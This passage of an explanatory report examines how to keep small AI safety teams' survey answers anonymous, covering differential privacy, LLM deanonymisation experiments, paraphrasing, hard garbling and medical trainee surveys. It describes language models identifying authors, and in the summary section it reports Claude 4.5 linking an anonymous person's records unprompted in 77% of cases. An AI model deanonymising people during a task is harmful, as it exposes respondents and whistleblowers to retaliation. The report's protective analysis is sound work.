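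Noisy figures can also look wrong, because the published count is negative half the time when nobody feels unsafe. If an administrator replaces negative counts with zero, the errors no longer cancel out, and a team in which everybody feels safe will appear to have an average of 0.5 people who feel unsafe.

### How repeated surveys use up the guarantee

Every further result from the same people reveals a little more about them. The simplest way to track the total is to add up the values of ε. Four quarterly surveys at ε = 1 add up to 4 over the year, which raises the limit on how much the odds can change from a factor of 2.7 to a factor of 55. If six people feel unsafe all year, a reader can average the four noisy counts, which halves the standard deviation of the noise from 1.4 people to 0.7.

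To keep the total ε at 1, the company has to run each survey at ε = 0.25, where the noise has a standard deviation of 5.7 people, nearly half the team. Extra questions count toward the same total. With five questions in each of four surveys, each result gets an ε of 0.05, and the standard deviation rises to 28 people, more than twice the size of the team. Under other versions of differential privacy, the total privacy loss grows more slowly over many results, but Near and Darais see no significant benefit when a company publishes only a few.

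A company should count its privacy budget over a person's whole time in the team rather than restart it each quarter. Near and Darais warn that a limit which resets every month protects what someone does in one month but not what they do every month, and distrust of a manager is likely to last longer than a quarter. Dashboard software should draw the noise once and store the result. If it draws new noise each time the page loads, someone who reloads the page 100 times and averages the results can cut the noise to 0.14 people.

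### Which questions survive

Ravi found that a noisy release remained useful when the true figure varied a lot compared with the noise. The same comparison applies to the safety team. The table assumes that everyone replies and that the company asks one question a year and publishes each count with ε = 1.

| Question | Truth | Chance that the noisy result is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Do at least six of the twelve feel unsafe? | None do | 0.1% |
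| Do at least six of the twelve feel unsafe? | Four do | 7% |
| Do at least six of the twelve feel unsafe? | Eleven do | 0.3% |
| Has the number risen since last year? | From none to six | 0.5% |
| Has the number risen since last year? | From one to two | 28% |
| Which of two teams has more people who feel unsafe? | Two in one, four in the other | 14% |

The published figures show large shifts and near-unanimous views, but they are unreliable for a trend of one person a year because they will move in the wrong direction more than a quarter of the time. Rankings of teams are also unreliable unless the gaps between teams are wide, and a company that ranks ten teams will probably put some in the wrong order.

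Missing answers have a similar effect. If nine members of a team of twelve respond each year and the number who report feeling unsafe rises from zero to six, the possible share of the whole team goes from 0–25% to 50–75%, so the share has certainly risen. If the number rises from one to two, the ranges are 8–33% and 17–42%, and the true share could have fallen.

A board that only needs to know whether to step in can ask for a yes-or-no trigger, such as whether at least six people feel unsafe, without seeing the count. Even without added noise, this reveals less than the count would. In a team of twelve, a manager who knows eleven of the answers learns the twelfth only if exactly five of those eleven people feel unsafe, but nobody can rule that case out in advance.

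*The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited* (2020) describes *AboveThreshold*, a privacy method for running such a trigger repeatedly. It adds noise to the threshold once and to each new count, reports only "below" until a noisy count reaches the noisy threshold, and then stops. A single ε covers all the rounds up to that point. This suits a quarterly survey in which most results are uneventful, but the method needs a group larger than twelve. *Clustering Algorithms for the Centralized and Local Models* (2017) guarantees accuracy to within (8/ε) × ln(2k/β), where k is the number of rounds and β is the chance of failure. For four surveys, ε = 1 and a 5% chance of failure, that margin is 41 people.

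Typical errors are much smaller than that worst case. In the standard version, the combined noise has a standard deviation of 6.3 people. If the threshold is six and nobody in the team feels unsafe, the first survey would still raise a false alarm 14% of the time. In the division of 412, the same noise is only 1.5 percentage points, but the division's figure moves by the same amount when half the safety team comes to feel unsafe.

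## Identifying the author of a written answer: experiments with language models

A company can round an average or add noise to a count, but it can't do that to a sentence. Many staff surveys also invite written comments, which can tell a board what went wrong as well as how many people are unhappy. They can also give away who wrote them. Suppose someone in a safety team of twelve writes:

> The bio evaluation finished three weeks after launch because nobody approved the contractor budget. I raised this twice in the Tuesday review and, frankly, got nowhere. Whats the point of testing a model thats already out??

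This invented comment is 36 words long. Its style offers some clues to the author, since a reader can compare the missing apostrophes, the doubled question mark and the word "frankly" with other things the team has written. Its content offers others. In this example, five of the twelve team members worked on the evaluation, but only one complained about the delay at the Tuesday review, so anyone who was there would recognise the author even if the punctuation were corrected.

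Managers have always been able to notice such clues. Language models now make them easy to find, even in the writing of strangers, and several experiments from 2026 measure how well the models do this.

### What only the author would know

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which its AI interviewer asked people how they used AI at work. The company first removed names and some other identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, looked at the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned published work. Li then used a language model with web search to link six of the 24 to specific publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

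Some of the six had described a thesis, which has only one author. The matches were based on content such as methods, timelines and the make-up of the research team. In several cases, identifying the person required combining details from different answers, which the interviewer had drawn out with follow-up questions.

Some participants had criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that might break their institution's rules. When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts released, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". An employer can't give that answer if it has promised staff that a survey is anonymous.

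Two other groups tried to identify people from the same interviews. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, ran a model on interviews with 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The researchers judged nine of the model's eleven identifications correct (82%). Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, confirmed six identifications, though they can't tell whether these are the same six people Li identified. All three groups had to check the names by hand, because the interviews don't come with a list of the participants' names.

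Lermen and colleagues tested a model on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities were known because they had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then asked the model, which could search the web, who each person was. It correctly identified 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. These users weren't trying to stay anonymous, so they are probably easier to identify than most.

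A further experiment by the same researchers shows how much the number of candidates matters. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's Hacker News account in pools of different sizes. They let the model abstain when unsure, so that 90% of the matches it gave were correct.

| Candidates | People matched to the right account |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 68% |
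| 10,000 | 63% |
| 89,000 | 55% |

Each tenfold cut in the number of candidates adds roughly nine percentage points. A team of twelve is near the top of the table, but in one respect the comparison overstates the attacker's chances. Ten forum users picked at random differ in city, profession and hobbies, whereas twelve safety researchers at one company have much of that in common. They differ in which evaluations they worked on and what they said in which meetings, and their manager knows more about this than anyone could find with a search engine.

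The amount of text matters too. Lermen and colleagues tried to match 9,781 Reddit users across film forums, using only what the users had written about films. At the same 90% standard, the model matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A survey comment containing one fact is more like the one-film case, unless that fact is as distinctive as the complaint in the Tuesday review.

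Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, had a language model write 822 interviews so that the correct identities would be known. Each interview drew on public information about a real person who had answered questions on Reddit under their own identity. They tested fifteen set-ups of models, most of them with web search, and the best five identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people. Success varied a lot by occupation. Counting only confident guesses, the set-ups identified an average of 51% of the professors but 6% of the actors, probably because public indexes record a professor's employer, field and publications. Safety researchers who publish are more like the professors than the actors in this respect.

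The same study tested the effect of using software to mask names. Wen and Li sampled 143 interviews in which at least one of twelve set-ups had already identified the person. After masking, at least one set-up still identified the person in 85.3% of the sample. This figure excludes people whom no set-up had identified before masking. The set-ups' average accuracy on the sample fell from 75.1% to 62.0%.

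Masking does so little because the clues are mostly in ordinary words, such as a job description mentioned alongside a project and a period of time. In the comment about the delayed evaluation, the software would probably mask only "Tuesday".

### How the author writes

Writing style can identify people even when they reveal no facts about themselves, although few experiments completely separate style from such facts. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Iyyer (2026) asked models who wrote a single text, with no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Nobody had published these reviews, so the model can't have memorised them.

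A Chinese news report by 一水 (2026), *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁*, gives further results from the study. The reviews came from 3,342 people, and the other four models' accuracy ranged from 5.4% to 48.8%. On 398 private reviews from other conferences, Fable 5.2 was right 56% of the time, rising to 68% for the longer standard reviews. A review also shows what its author works on and which papers they know, so the accuracy can't be attributed to writing style alone.

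Accuracy depended on how much of a person's writing the model had seen in training. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, describes how Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words about a Ukrainian television comedy. But Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that the model could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names. In a safety team, researchers with papers and blogs are therefore probably at more risk of being identified than engineers who write only internal documents.

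An employer can close that gap because it has the internal documents. Piper predicts that companies will soon be able to paste an anonymous review from Glassdoor, a site where staff rate employers, into an AI model and learn who wrote it. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) shows that an archive of earlier writing can help a model identify an author. In its experiment, a model listed 20 possible authors for each of 1,000 news articles. The list included the true author 1.2% of the time when the model used web search and its own knowledge, and 78.1% of the time with a database of earlier articles by many possible authors.

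A manager already has the list of candidates, so the harder step is choosing among them. Zhang and Zhang's results on that step, without the database, were much weaker. They gave GPT-4.1, now an old model, ten articles by each of three journalists and asked which journalist, if any, had written a new article. Their best method scored 29 on F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed authors and false accusations.

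### A dozen colleagues and a short comment

Three sources report experiments with about as many candidate authors as a safety team has members. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (Habib, Adewumi and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on blog posts. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review article, describes an earlier test with a larger model, Llama 3 70B. *I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports on a classifier trained on short Google reviews by the nine most frequent reviewers in Illinois. A random guess would be right about one time in ten in each experiment.

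| Source | Candidates | Known writing by each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habib and colleagues, small language models | 10 bloggers | one post | 43% correct at best |
| Habib and colleagues, numerical style profiles | 10 bloggers | one post | 57% correct at best |
| *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* | 10 bloggers or film reviewers | one text | about 85% correct |
| Khan and colleagues | 9 reviewers | hundreds of reviews | F1 of 77 |

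The 57% is 17 posts out of 30. It is the best result from many settings that Habib and colleagues tried on the same 30 posts, so accuracy may be lower on new posts. But their language models were small and old by late 2026 standards, and the earlier result of 85% suggests that a larger model can do much better with the same single sample.

None of these experiments matches a safety team's survey. Bloggers and reviewers choose their own subjects, and each has favourites, which makes them easier to tell apart. Colleagues answering the same question have less room to differ. *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) comes closer because it tests authorship methods on reports about American law by a small set of analysts at the Congressional Research Service, who share a topic, an audience and a formal style. But the analysts wrote whole reports, while a survey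 comment may be two sentences long.

The experiment closest in group size is by Ko and colleagues, who gave a model 30 ChatGPT conversations from their own research group, which had at most twelve possible users. The researchers had masked names, email addresses and file paths. The model correctly named one member of the group by combining location, research topic, role and the timing of events with public information. Unlike a manager, it had no list of members to choose from, but it did have 30 conversations to work with. Most of them narrowed the search only to a broad group of people.

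The employer's advantages are therefore a short list of candidates, years of their writing and knowledge of who did what. The respondent is protected mainly by the shortness of the answer. Each of Wen and Li's interviews contains about 800 words of answers, more than twenty times the length of the comment about the evaluation. A short answer protects better against analysis of style, which needs enough text for habits to show, than against identification from content. A single sentence can easily contain four yes-or-no facts, which can distinguish up to sixteen people.

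Weak clues from content and style also add up. Suppose the comment consisted only of its first sentence, so that its content pointed equally to the five people who worked on the evaluation. Suppose also that a style tool picks the right person out of the twelve 57% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other eleven, at 3.9% each. If it picks one of the five, the chance that it is right is 0.57 / (0.57 + 4 × 0.039), or 78%. If it picks anyone else, which happens 27% of the time, the manager knows it is wrong.

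More than one accusation in five would be false, which would make this poor evidence in a disciplinary hearing, but it might still be enough for a manager to stop trusting someone. The tool's accuracy would probably fall below 57% on a 36-word comment, though a frontier model with a large archive could raise it again. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

### Four ways to protect a comment

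A company can replace the comment box with closed questions, have a language model paraphrase each comment, publish only a summary of themes, or leave the comments with an outside organisation. The table shows each option applied to the comment about the delayed evaluation.

| Protection | What the manager reads | Who could have written it |
|---|---|---|
| None | The full comment | One person |
| Closed question | "Did any safety evaluation finish after release?" Yes: 4 of 12 | Any of the twelve |
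| Paraphrase | "The biological evaluation ended three weeks after release because no one had approved the contractor budget. I mentioned this at two Tuesday reviews, without result." | One person |
| Summary of themes | "Some staff feel that evaluations finish too late to affect releases." | Any of the twelve |
| Comments held outside | "A biological evaluation finished after release because of a budget delay." | Five people |

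A closed question removes the author's style and nearly all the content. It leaves a small count, which carries the usual risks from subtraction and unanimous answers. The board learns that four people know of a late evaluation, but not that an unapproved budget held it up, which is the part the board could fix. A closed question can also only detect problems that the survey's designer anticipated.

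Paraphrasing works well against attempts to identify an author by style. When Khan and colleagues had a small language model reword the Google reviews, the classifier's F1 fell from 77 to 29. It fell to 21 when the model was first given a description of each author's habits and told to suppress them. But the protection depends on how the attacker trains the classifier and which model does the rewording. An attacker who retrained the classifier on reworded reviews brought F1 back up to 35, and when a different language model reworded the reviews, F1 fell only to 48.

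Rewording also loses some meaning. The similarity between the original and reworded reviews was 0.79 for plain paraphrase and 0.71 for the version that suppressed writing habits, where 1 means no change. One blog article on "human stupidity" became a piece about "human behavior patterns". If a safety researcher calls a decision reckless, a similar edit could remove the warning.

The larger problem is that a faithful paraphrase keeps the facts, so the reworded comment still mentions the Tuesday review and still identifies its author. In Wen and Li's sample of 143 interviews, masking names and then paraphrasing reduced average identification accuracy to 45.9%. Deleting the passages that a trained model judged most revealing reduced it to 35.1%, and replacing personal details with false ones reduced it to 34.2%, although some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors.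 False details would still be a bad choice for a safety survey, because a board that read "chemical" instead of "biological" would investigate the wrong evaluation.

A summary of themes hides the style and detail of individual comments if several people raised each theme. In a team of twelve, perhaps five will write anything, and only one may mention the contractor budget. If the company requires three comments per theme, the summary will omit the budget. Such a rule is most likely to exclude warnings that only one person is in a position to give. Without the rule, a "theme" can be one person's comment reworded.

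If a language model writes the summary, the company should not give the model access to personnel records. Ko and colleagues gave models two tables of ten people each, one anonymous and one not, with exactly one person in both, and asked an ordinary business question that required both tables. Without being asked to identify anyone, Claude 4.5 linked the person's two records in 77% of cases and GPT-5 did so in 13%. When instructed to protect privacy, Claude linked the records in only 7% of cases, but it completed 92% of tasks, down from 97%.

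If an outside organisation holds the comments, the manager doesn't see the original words, but someone can go back to them if the problem turns out to be serious. How much the board learns depends on what the outsider passes on. In the example, the board finds out about the budget but not that someone had raised it twice and got nowhere, which is arguably more worrying. An outsider also can't easily tell which details could reveal who wrote a comment. "The Tuesday review" looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that only one person complained there. The author does know, so the outsider could show them the proposed wording before the company sees it, if the survey form allows this without recording who they are.

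## Whether protection makes people more candid: experiments

Noise, pooling and edited comments all reduce the information a company gets, but they may still be worth using if people who feel protected answer more honestly. Researchers have tested this by asking people the same questions under different kinds of protection. Some protections produced many more admissions, while others made little difference or made the answers less accurate.

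### Anonymous and confidential questionnaires

The clearest result in favour of anonymity comes from *The impact of anonymity on responses to sensitive questions* (Ong and Weiss, 2000). The researchers gave a questionnaire to 155 undergraduates and had independent evidence of whether 79 of them had cheated. Of those who had cheated, 25% admitted it when the questionnaire was confidential and 74% when it was anonymous. The researchers could check these admissions against what the students had done, whereas most experiments of this kind can only count admissions and assume that more is better.

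In three studies of college students, Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues (2012, *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports*) found that complete anonymity sometimes increased admissions of undesirable behaviour but also made answers less accurate and more careless. They suggest that people who can't be held to account have less reason to lie but also less reason to answer carefully.

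Both results can be right. Students who have cheated know that they have, so they will answer truthfully unless they want to hide it. A question such as "How often in the past year did a deadline shorten a safety test?" takes some effort to answer, and people may make less effort when they are anonymous.

*Confidentiality assurances and response*, a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, found no general benefit from promising more confidentiality. The promise improved response slightly when the questions were sensitive.

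Protection can also change who replies. Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*, posted a questionnaire about sexual abuse, combat and mental health to 324 male veterans of the 1991 Gulf War. They randomly assigned each man to one of three levels of privacy:

- a visible identification number on the questionnaire
- a number only on the return envelope, which staff separated from the questionnaire on arrival
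- no number on either, with a separate numbered postcard to show that the man had replied

Reports of sexual abuse did not rise with each level of privacy, as would be expected if privacy simply made people more honest. The share reporting abuse ranged from 13.6% to 33.3% and was highest in the envelope group, which had the middle level of privacy. Response rates were similar, at 56% to 63%, but Murdoch and colleagues suspect that the three methods attracted different kinds of men. A company that switches to an anonymous survey could likewise see more complaints only because worried staff have started replying.

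The researchers put a short code on every questionnaire, including the anonymous ones, so they could compare men who replied with those who didn't. They disguised it as part of the return address. The code recorded details such as age group, branch of service and whether the man received disability benefits. A single code could apply to hundreds of thousands of veterans, so it identified nobody, but a code like this would not be safe in a team of twelve.

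### From randomised response to hard garbling

In 1965 Warner proposed randomised response, which protects people by making their answers ambiguous. As *Two New Nonrandomized Response Models for Surveys on Sensitive Topics* explains, each respondent gets one of two statements at random, with unequal probabilities. One might be "I cheated in an exam" and the other its opposite. The respondent says "true" or "false" without revealing which statement it was. The researcher can't tell from any single answer whether that person cheated, but knows the probabilities and can use them to estimate how many people did.

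In a simpler version, the respondent secretly rolls a die, says "yes" on a 1 or 2, and answers truthfully otherwise. If people follow these instructions, a "yes" does little to show that the respondent has a complaint. But someone who has nothing to report and rolls a 1 or 2 may say "no" anyway, to avoid seeming to complain. If everyone in that position does so, every "yes" is a real complaint, and the method no longer protects the people who complain.

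Hard garbling solves this by having the survey software, rather than the respondent, randomize the answers. The software records every "yes" as "yes" and a random share of "no" answers as "yes" too. Respondents cannot opt out of the false complaints, and the researcher knows how often they occur.

*Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) compares direct questions, randomised response and hard garbling. In its theory, when people fear retaliation, randomised response is no better than a direct question, but hard garbling can help. In the laboratory experiments, hard garbling did outperform direct questions, although randomised response worked better than the theory predicted. False accusations slightly but persistently biased the estimates.

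The case for garbling also applies to what an organisation does with a complaint. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models a manager who can threaten to punish a whistleblower if anyone intervenes. If the organisation acts only when someone complains, the manager can infer from its action that someone did. An earlier version, *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (2014), recommends first making people willing to complain and then strengthening enforcement, without changing how much an intervention reveals about who complained. A board could apply this to safety teams by also reviewing some at random, so that a review doesn't prove that a team's last survey went badly.

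### The experiment with 2,245 garment workers

*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) reports the main workplace test of hard garbling. The researchers worked with a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh whose senior managers wanted to know how supervisors treated workers. In 2021, interviewers from a university research institute phoned 2,245 workers from two factories outside working hours. They asked each worker whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. Each question listed several actions and required a single yes or no.

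The researchers randomly assigned workers to nine groups, which combined three changes to the survey:

- **Hard garbling.** About half the workers answered direct questions. For the rest, the system changed 20% of "no" answers to "yes", and the interviewer explained this beforehand.
- **Team identifiers.** In most groups, interviewers asked for the worker's production team and supervisor. In the others, they left these questions out.
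- **Rapport.** Some interviewers went straight to the questions, while others first chatted about family and hobbies, in a short or a long version.

The comparison group had direct questions, team identifiers and no extra conversation. The table shows its reporting rates and the estimated effect of two of the changes. The figures for removing team identifiers come from slides that Heath, one of the researchers, presented in December 2024.

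| Reported harassment | Direct questions | Rise under hard garbling | Change without team identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points (45%) | 0.9 points, not significant |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 points (290%) | 2.8 points, not significant |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 points (271%) | 0.5 points, not significant |

The increases in percentage points are almost the same for all three kinds of harassment. The percentage increases differ so much because the starting rates differ. In a comparison group of about 400, a rate of 1.5% or 1.8% is only six or seven workers, so the figures of 290% and 271% are much less certain than they look. The increases themselves are statistically significant.

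Garbling might have this effect for two reasons. A recorded "yes" is less incriminating, because the system could have produced it. Answering "no" also protects a worker less, since the system may record a complaint from them anyway.

Some of the rise may be due to an assurance in the script for the garbled survey, "Our system is set up so that it's safe to report an issue", which the direct survey lacked. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that workers might have trusted this assurance without understanding the garbling. Confusion doesn't seem to explain the result, though. The workers averaged less than seven years of schooling, but in a 2022 draft by the same researchers, only 8.8% of those in the garbled survey got either of two comprehension questions wrong. When the researchers changed all of those workers' answers to "no", the estimated rises shrank but remained positive.

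Nobody checked whether the extra reports were true. The researchers assume that workers don't invent harassment, which is plausible in a place where reporting carries a stigma. As a partial test, they looked at whether garbling had a larger effect on workers with enough schooling to become supervisors, who might gain from getting a supervisor into trouble. They found no consistent sign that it did.

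### Removing the team's name

Removing team identifiers, the protection most like leaving "safety team" off a company survey, did not significantly raise reporting of any kind of harassment. This is possibly because the interviewers phoned workers on numbers supplied by the company, so workers could assume the caller knew who they were.

The change may still have had an effect. For physical harassment, the margin of error runs from slightly below zero to more than six points. The 2022 draft reported a significant rise of 4.1 points. The later analysis dropped another 53 interviews by an interviewer who hadn't followed the procedure for entering answers, and the estimate fell to about three points.

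The drawback of leaving out team identifiers is much clearer, because nobody can then calculate how many teams have a problem. Using identifiers, Boudreau and colleagues estimated that 72% of teams had at least one worker who had been threatened, 40% had one who had been sexually harassed and 25% had one who had been physically harassed. If a team had one victim, the chance of a second was 17% for threats, 14% for physical harassment and 8% for sexual harassment, so a company that waited for two complaints from the same team would miss most cases.

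These estimates also changed the advice to the company. According to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*, the researchers told senior managers that firing every offender would be very costly and that changing managers' behaviour might cost less. If only a few supervisors had been responsible for the harassment, firing them might have been better.

### Hard garbling in a team of twelve

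Suppose a safety team of twelve answers the question "Are you afraid to raise a safety concern?" and the software changes each "no" to "yes" with a probability of 20%. Let n be the number of people, T the number who really say yes, π the garbling rate and R the number of recorded yeses. All T real yeses stay, and on average a share π of the other n − T answers joins them:

average R = T + π(n − T)

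Solving for T gives the estimator, the formula that turns the recorded count into an estimate of the real one:

estimated T = (R − πn) / (1 − π) = (R − 2.4) / 0.8

Four recorded yeses therefore give an estimate of two. If the true number is two, the estimate is right on average, but it varies a lot. Each of the ten "no" answers has a 20% chance of changing to "yes", so the recorded count has a variance of 10 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and a standard deviation of 1.26. Dividing by 0.8 gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 1.6 people, or 13 percentage points.

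Four recorded yeses are also weak evidence that anyone is afraid. If all twelve people say no, the software still records four or more yeses 21% of the time. If two people say yes, there is an 11% chance that the software changes none of the other answers, and the estimated number of people who said yes is then −0.5.

The software never changes a "yes" to a "no", so if it records four yeses and everyone answered honestly, at most four people are afraid. A board that would intervene only if half the team were afraid can then safely wait.

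For a manager who obtains the individual records, a recorded yes multiplies the odds that the person complained by 1/π, which is five here. If q was the manager's suspicion beforehand, it becomes:

q / (q + π(1 − q))

A manager who expects one complaint among the twelve would put the chance that an average member complained at 1/12, or 8%. A recorded yes raises that chance to 31%, so the person probably said no. But if the manager already thinks there is an 80% chance that someone complained, because of what they said in a meeting, a recorded yes raises it to 95%. Garbling therefore protects known critics least. A higher garbling rate protects everyone better but makes the estimate worse.

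| Garbling rate | Standard deviation of the estimate, if two say yes | Suspicion after a recorded yes, from 8% | From 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 1.1 people | 48% | 98% |
| 20% | 1.6 people | 31% | 95% |
| 50% | 3.2 people | 15% | 89% |

Garbling can also cast suspicion on people who had no complaint. If two people answer "yes" and the garbling rate is 20%, the software adds two false yeses on average, so a manager who sees the records may suspect four people. Garbling doesn't meet the formal standard of differential privacy, because a recorded "no" is always genuine.

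Boudreau and colleagues reduced the error by fixing the number of false complaints in advance, which they call blocked garbling. In their factories, the system selected two of every ten workers and recorded a "yes" for them whatever they said. If the software selects exactly two of the twelve people in the safety team, and two people really say yes, the standard deviation of the estimate falls to 0.6 people. The team loses some protection, though, because three recorded yeses would mean that at least one is real, whereas under ordinary garbling all three could be false.

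Repeating the survey also weakens the protection. If the software draws new random changes every quarter, someone who is always afraid is recorded as a "yes" every time, while someone who is never afraid has only a 0.16% chance of four recorded "yes" answers in a row. A manager who sees four from the same person could go from 8% to 98% confident that the person is afraid. If the software instead changes the same people's answers every time, anyone whose record goes from "no" to "yes" must really have changed their answer. To avoid both problems, the administrator has to prevent each person's records from being linked across rounds, which is difficult if the records carry any metadata.

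The factory experiment avoided most of these difficulties because it was large and workers answered each question once. It sampled only teams with at least 15 workers, which averaged 53. With about 1,000 workers in the garbled survey, even ordinary garbling would have added an error of only about 1.5 percentage points to the overall rates. The team estimates were averages across 112 teams and did not show which teams had a problem.

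Whether garbling makes the result for one small team more accurate depends on how much people hide when asked directly. Suppose four of the twelve are afraid and all four would say so under garbling, where the estimate has a standard deviation of 1.4 people. If they hid their fear as much as the factory workers hid physical harassment, only one of the four would answer a direct question honestly. The direct result would be three people too low, so garbling would be more accurate. If they hid it only about as much as the workers hid threats, about three would answer honestly, and the direct result would be about one person too low, which is less than the typical error from garbling.

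### From harassment to views on AI risk

Nobody seems to have tested hard garbling on an AI company's staff. Boudreau and colleagues asked about specific acts by a supervisor, whereas a safety survey also asks for opinions. Evidence from China suggests that protection can affect the opinions people state too. *Survey approach gleans truer responses to dangerous questions* (Quirk's) reports that stated support for the Chinese Communist Party fell sharply in a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. This at least shows that people sometimes hide their views of those in power over them.

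Opinions on AI risk are harder to garble, however, because hard garbling protects only people who say yes, and it isn't always clear which answer needs protection. A researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous to release may fear the company's leadership, while one who thinks the danger is exaggerated may fear the other eleven people on the safety team. A question such as "Have you held back a safety concern in the past year?" suits the method better, since yes is clearly the riskier answer and the question is about something that either happened or didn't.

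Researchers at AI companies are probably less afraid than garment workers, because they can find other jobs more easily and some already criticise their employers in public. If so, there is less hidden discomfort for garbling to reveal. Even within the factories, garbling raised reports of threats by about 12 points among men and 3 among women, although that gap could be due to chance. AI researchers would understand the method more easily than most factory workers did, but they would also notice that it does little to protect someone the manager already suspects.

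Staff would also have to trust whoever runs the survey. In Bangladesh the interviewers heard the real answers, and workers had only the interviewers' promise that nobody else would learn them. An online survey could garble each answer before storing it, but staff would still need an outsider to confirm that the software does this. Respondents who roll a die create the noise themselves and don't need to trust anyone, so Boudreau and colleagues concede that randomised response may be preferable where people don't trust the survey organisation.

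Garbled answers also limit what a board can do next. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023) suggests that a garbled report could justify sending a manager to a training seminar or reviewing their work more thoroughly, but that firing one would require further investigation. For a safety team, a high estimate could justify having an outsider interview all twelve people, including those whose recorded answer was "no", so that an invitation wouldn't show who had complained.

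## How long-running staff surveys treat small units

Regulators have surveyed doctors in training for many years, often in groups smaller than an AI safety team. A medical programme may have only two or three trainees, who depend on the senior doctors they are rating, and bad results can threaten the programme's accreditation. Large surveys of British health workers and US federal employees also include small units, though less depends on each unit's result.

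### The US survey of doctors in training

The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) accredits the programmes that train American doctors as specialists. Each year it surveys the trainees in every programme, whatever its size. According to ACGME's *Resident/Fellow and Faculty Surveys*, the survey is meant to give early warning that a programme may be breaking accreditation requirements. Its topics include whether trainees can raise concerns "without fear or intimidation", which is close to what the EU Code suggests AI companies ask.

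A programme receives a report on its own results if at least four trainees were due to take part and at least 70% of them completed the survey. A report on a programme of four can therefore be based on only three trainees' answers. ACGME flags programmes that miss the 70% target, and its review committees may take further action.

AAAAI (2025), the association of American allergy specialists, describes most programmes in its field as small. ACGME expects a 100% response from programmes with fewer than four trainees and pools their answers across years. It issues their first report after at least three years of surveys, and a report can include up to four previous years.

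If a two-year fellowship admits one person a year, three annual surveys produce six sets of answers from four people, two of whom have left by the time the report appears. Those two have less to fear from their old supervisors than members of a safety team would if their company pooled four quarterly surveys of the same twelve people. But pooling causes a long delay, because a programme that shrinks from four trainees to three gets no pooled report until it has two years of small surveys.

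ACGME's *Survey Response Anonymity* says that individual responses are anonymous and that the council doesn't connect them with names. But each trainee gets a personal link, which would normally make a survey confidential rather than anonymous. The trainee's own programme sends the link and any reminders. According to ACGME (2022), programme administrators can see who is due to take part, but not the questions or anyone's answers.

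In small programmes, a few answers can also produce alarming percentages. Alliance for Academic Internal Medicine's *ACGME Resident Survey FAQs* gives the example of a programme with four residents, where two unfavourable answers produce a "non-compliance" rate of 50%. According to *ACGME Survey FAQs*, the committee that reviews internal medicine programmes allows for this by considering how many other warning signs a programme has and whether the survey flagged it in earlier years. A board could likewise read a small safety team's result alongside resignations, delayed evaluations and previous surveys.

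### The UK survey and its written comments

The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, runs a survey like ACGME's that also asks about speaking up. GMC (2026) reported that trainees had become more confident about reporting discrimination. In *Your privacy and confidentiality*, the GMC promises not to publish results for a specialty or site with fewer than three trainees. Those trainees' answers still count towards larger totals, so someone may be able to recover them by subtraction.

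The survey is confidential because the GMC holds data on each trainee. The GMC's *National training survey briefing note 2B* (2025) describes how regional training bodies submit those records before the survey opens, and refers to reports that cover several years. GMC survey staff and their research partners can see individual answers to the multiple-choice questions.

People who use the results can also build their own breakdowns with a reporting tool. In 2026 the GMC made this tool faster and added new groupings to some of its standard reports. GMC's *Changes to survey reporting in 2026* (2026) presents these changes as improvements for users and mentions no check on what someone could learn by comparing several breakdowns.

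Written comments get much less protection than multiple-choice answers. If a trainee reports a concern about patient safety or bullying, the GMC can pass on the exact words to the people responsible for training at the trainee's hospital, along with the trainee's location, specialty and level of training. Those details would identify a trainee who was the only one at that level in the department. The GMC normally withholds the name, but it will share it if an investigation needs it, and will tell the trainee.

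The GMC does this so that someone can fix the problem, but trainees may write less as a result. MDDUS's *Big drop in trainee whistleblowing amidst anonymity fears* (2014) reports that 2,746 trainees, or 5.2%, submitted comments on patient safety in 2013. In 2014 the GMC told respondents that it couldn't guarantee their anonymity, and only 404 (0.8%) submitted comments.

That is an 85% fall in comments, but the warning wasn't the only change. The GMC had also altered how it ran the survey and encouraged trainees to report concerns locally, so some may have gone to their hospitals instead. The figures don't show how many trainees told no one because they feared being identified.

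### The NHS and the US federal government

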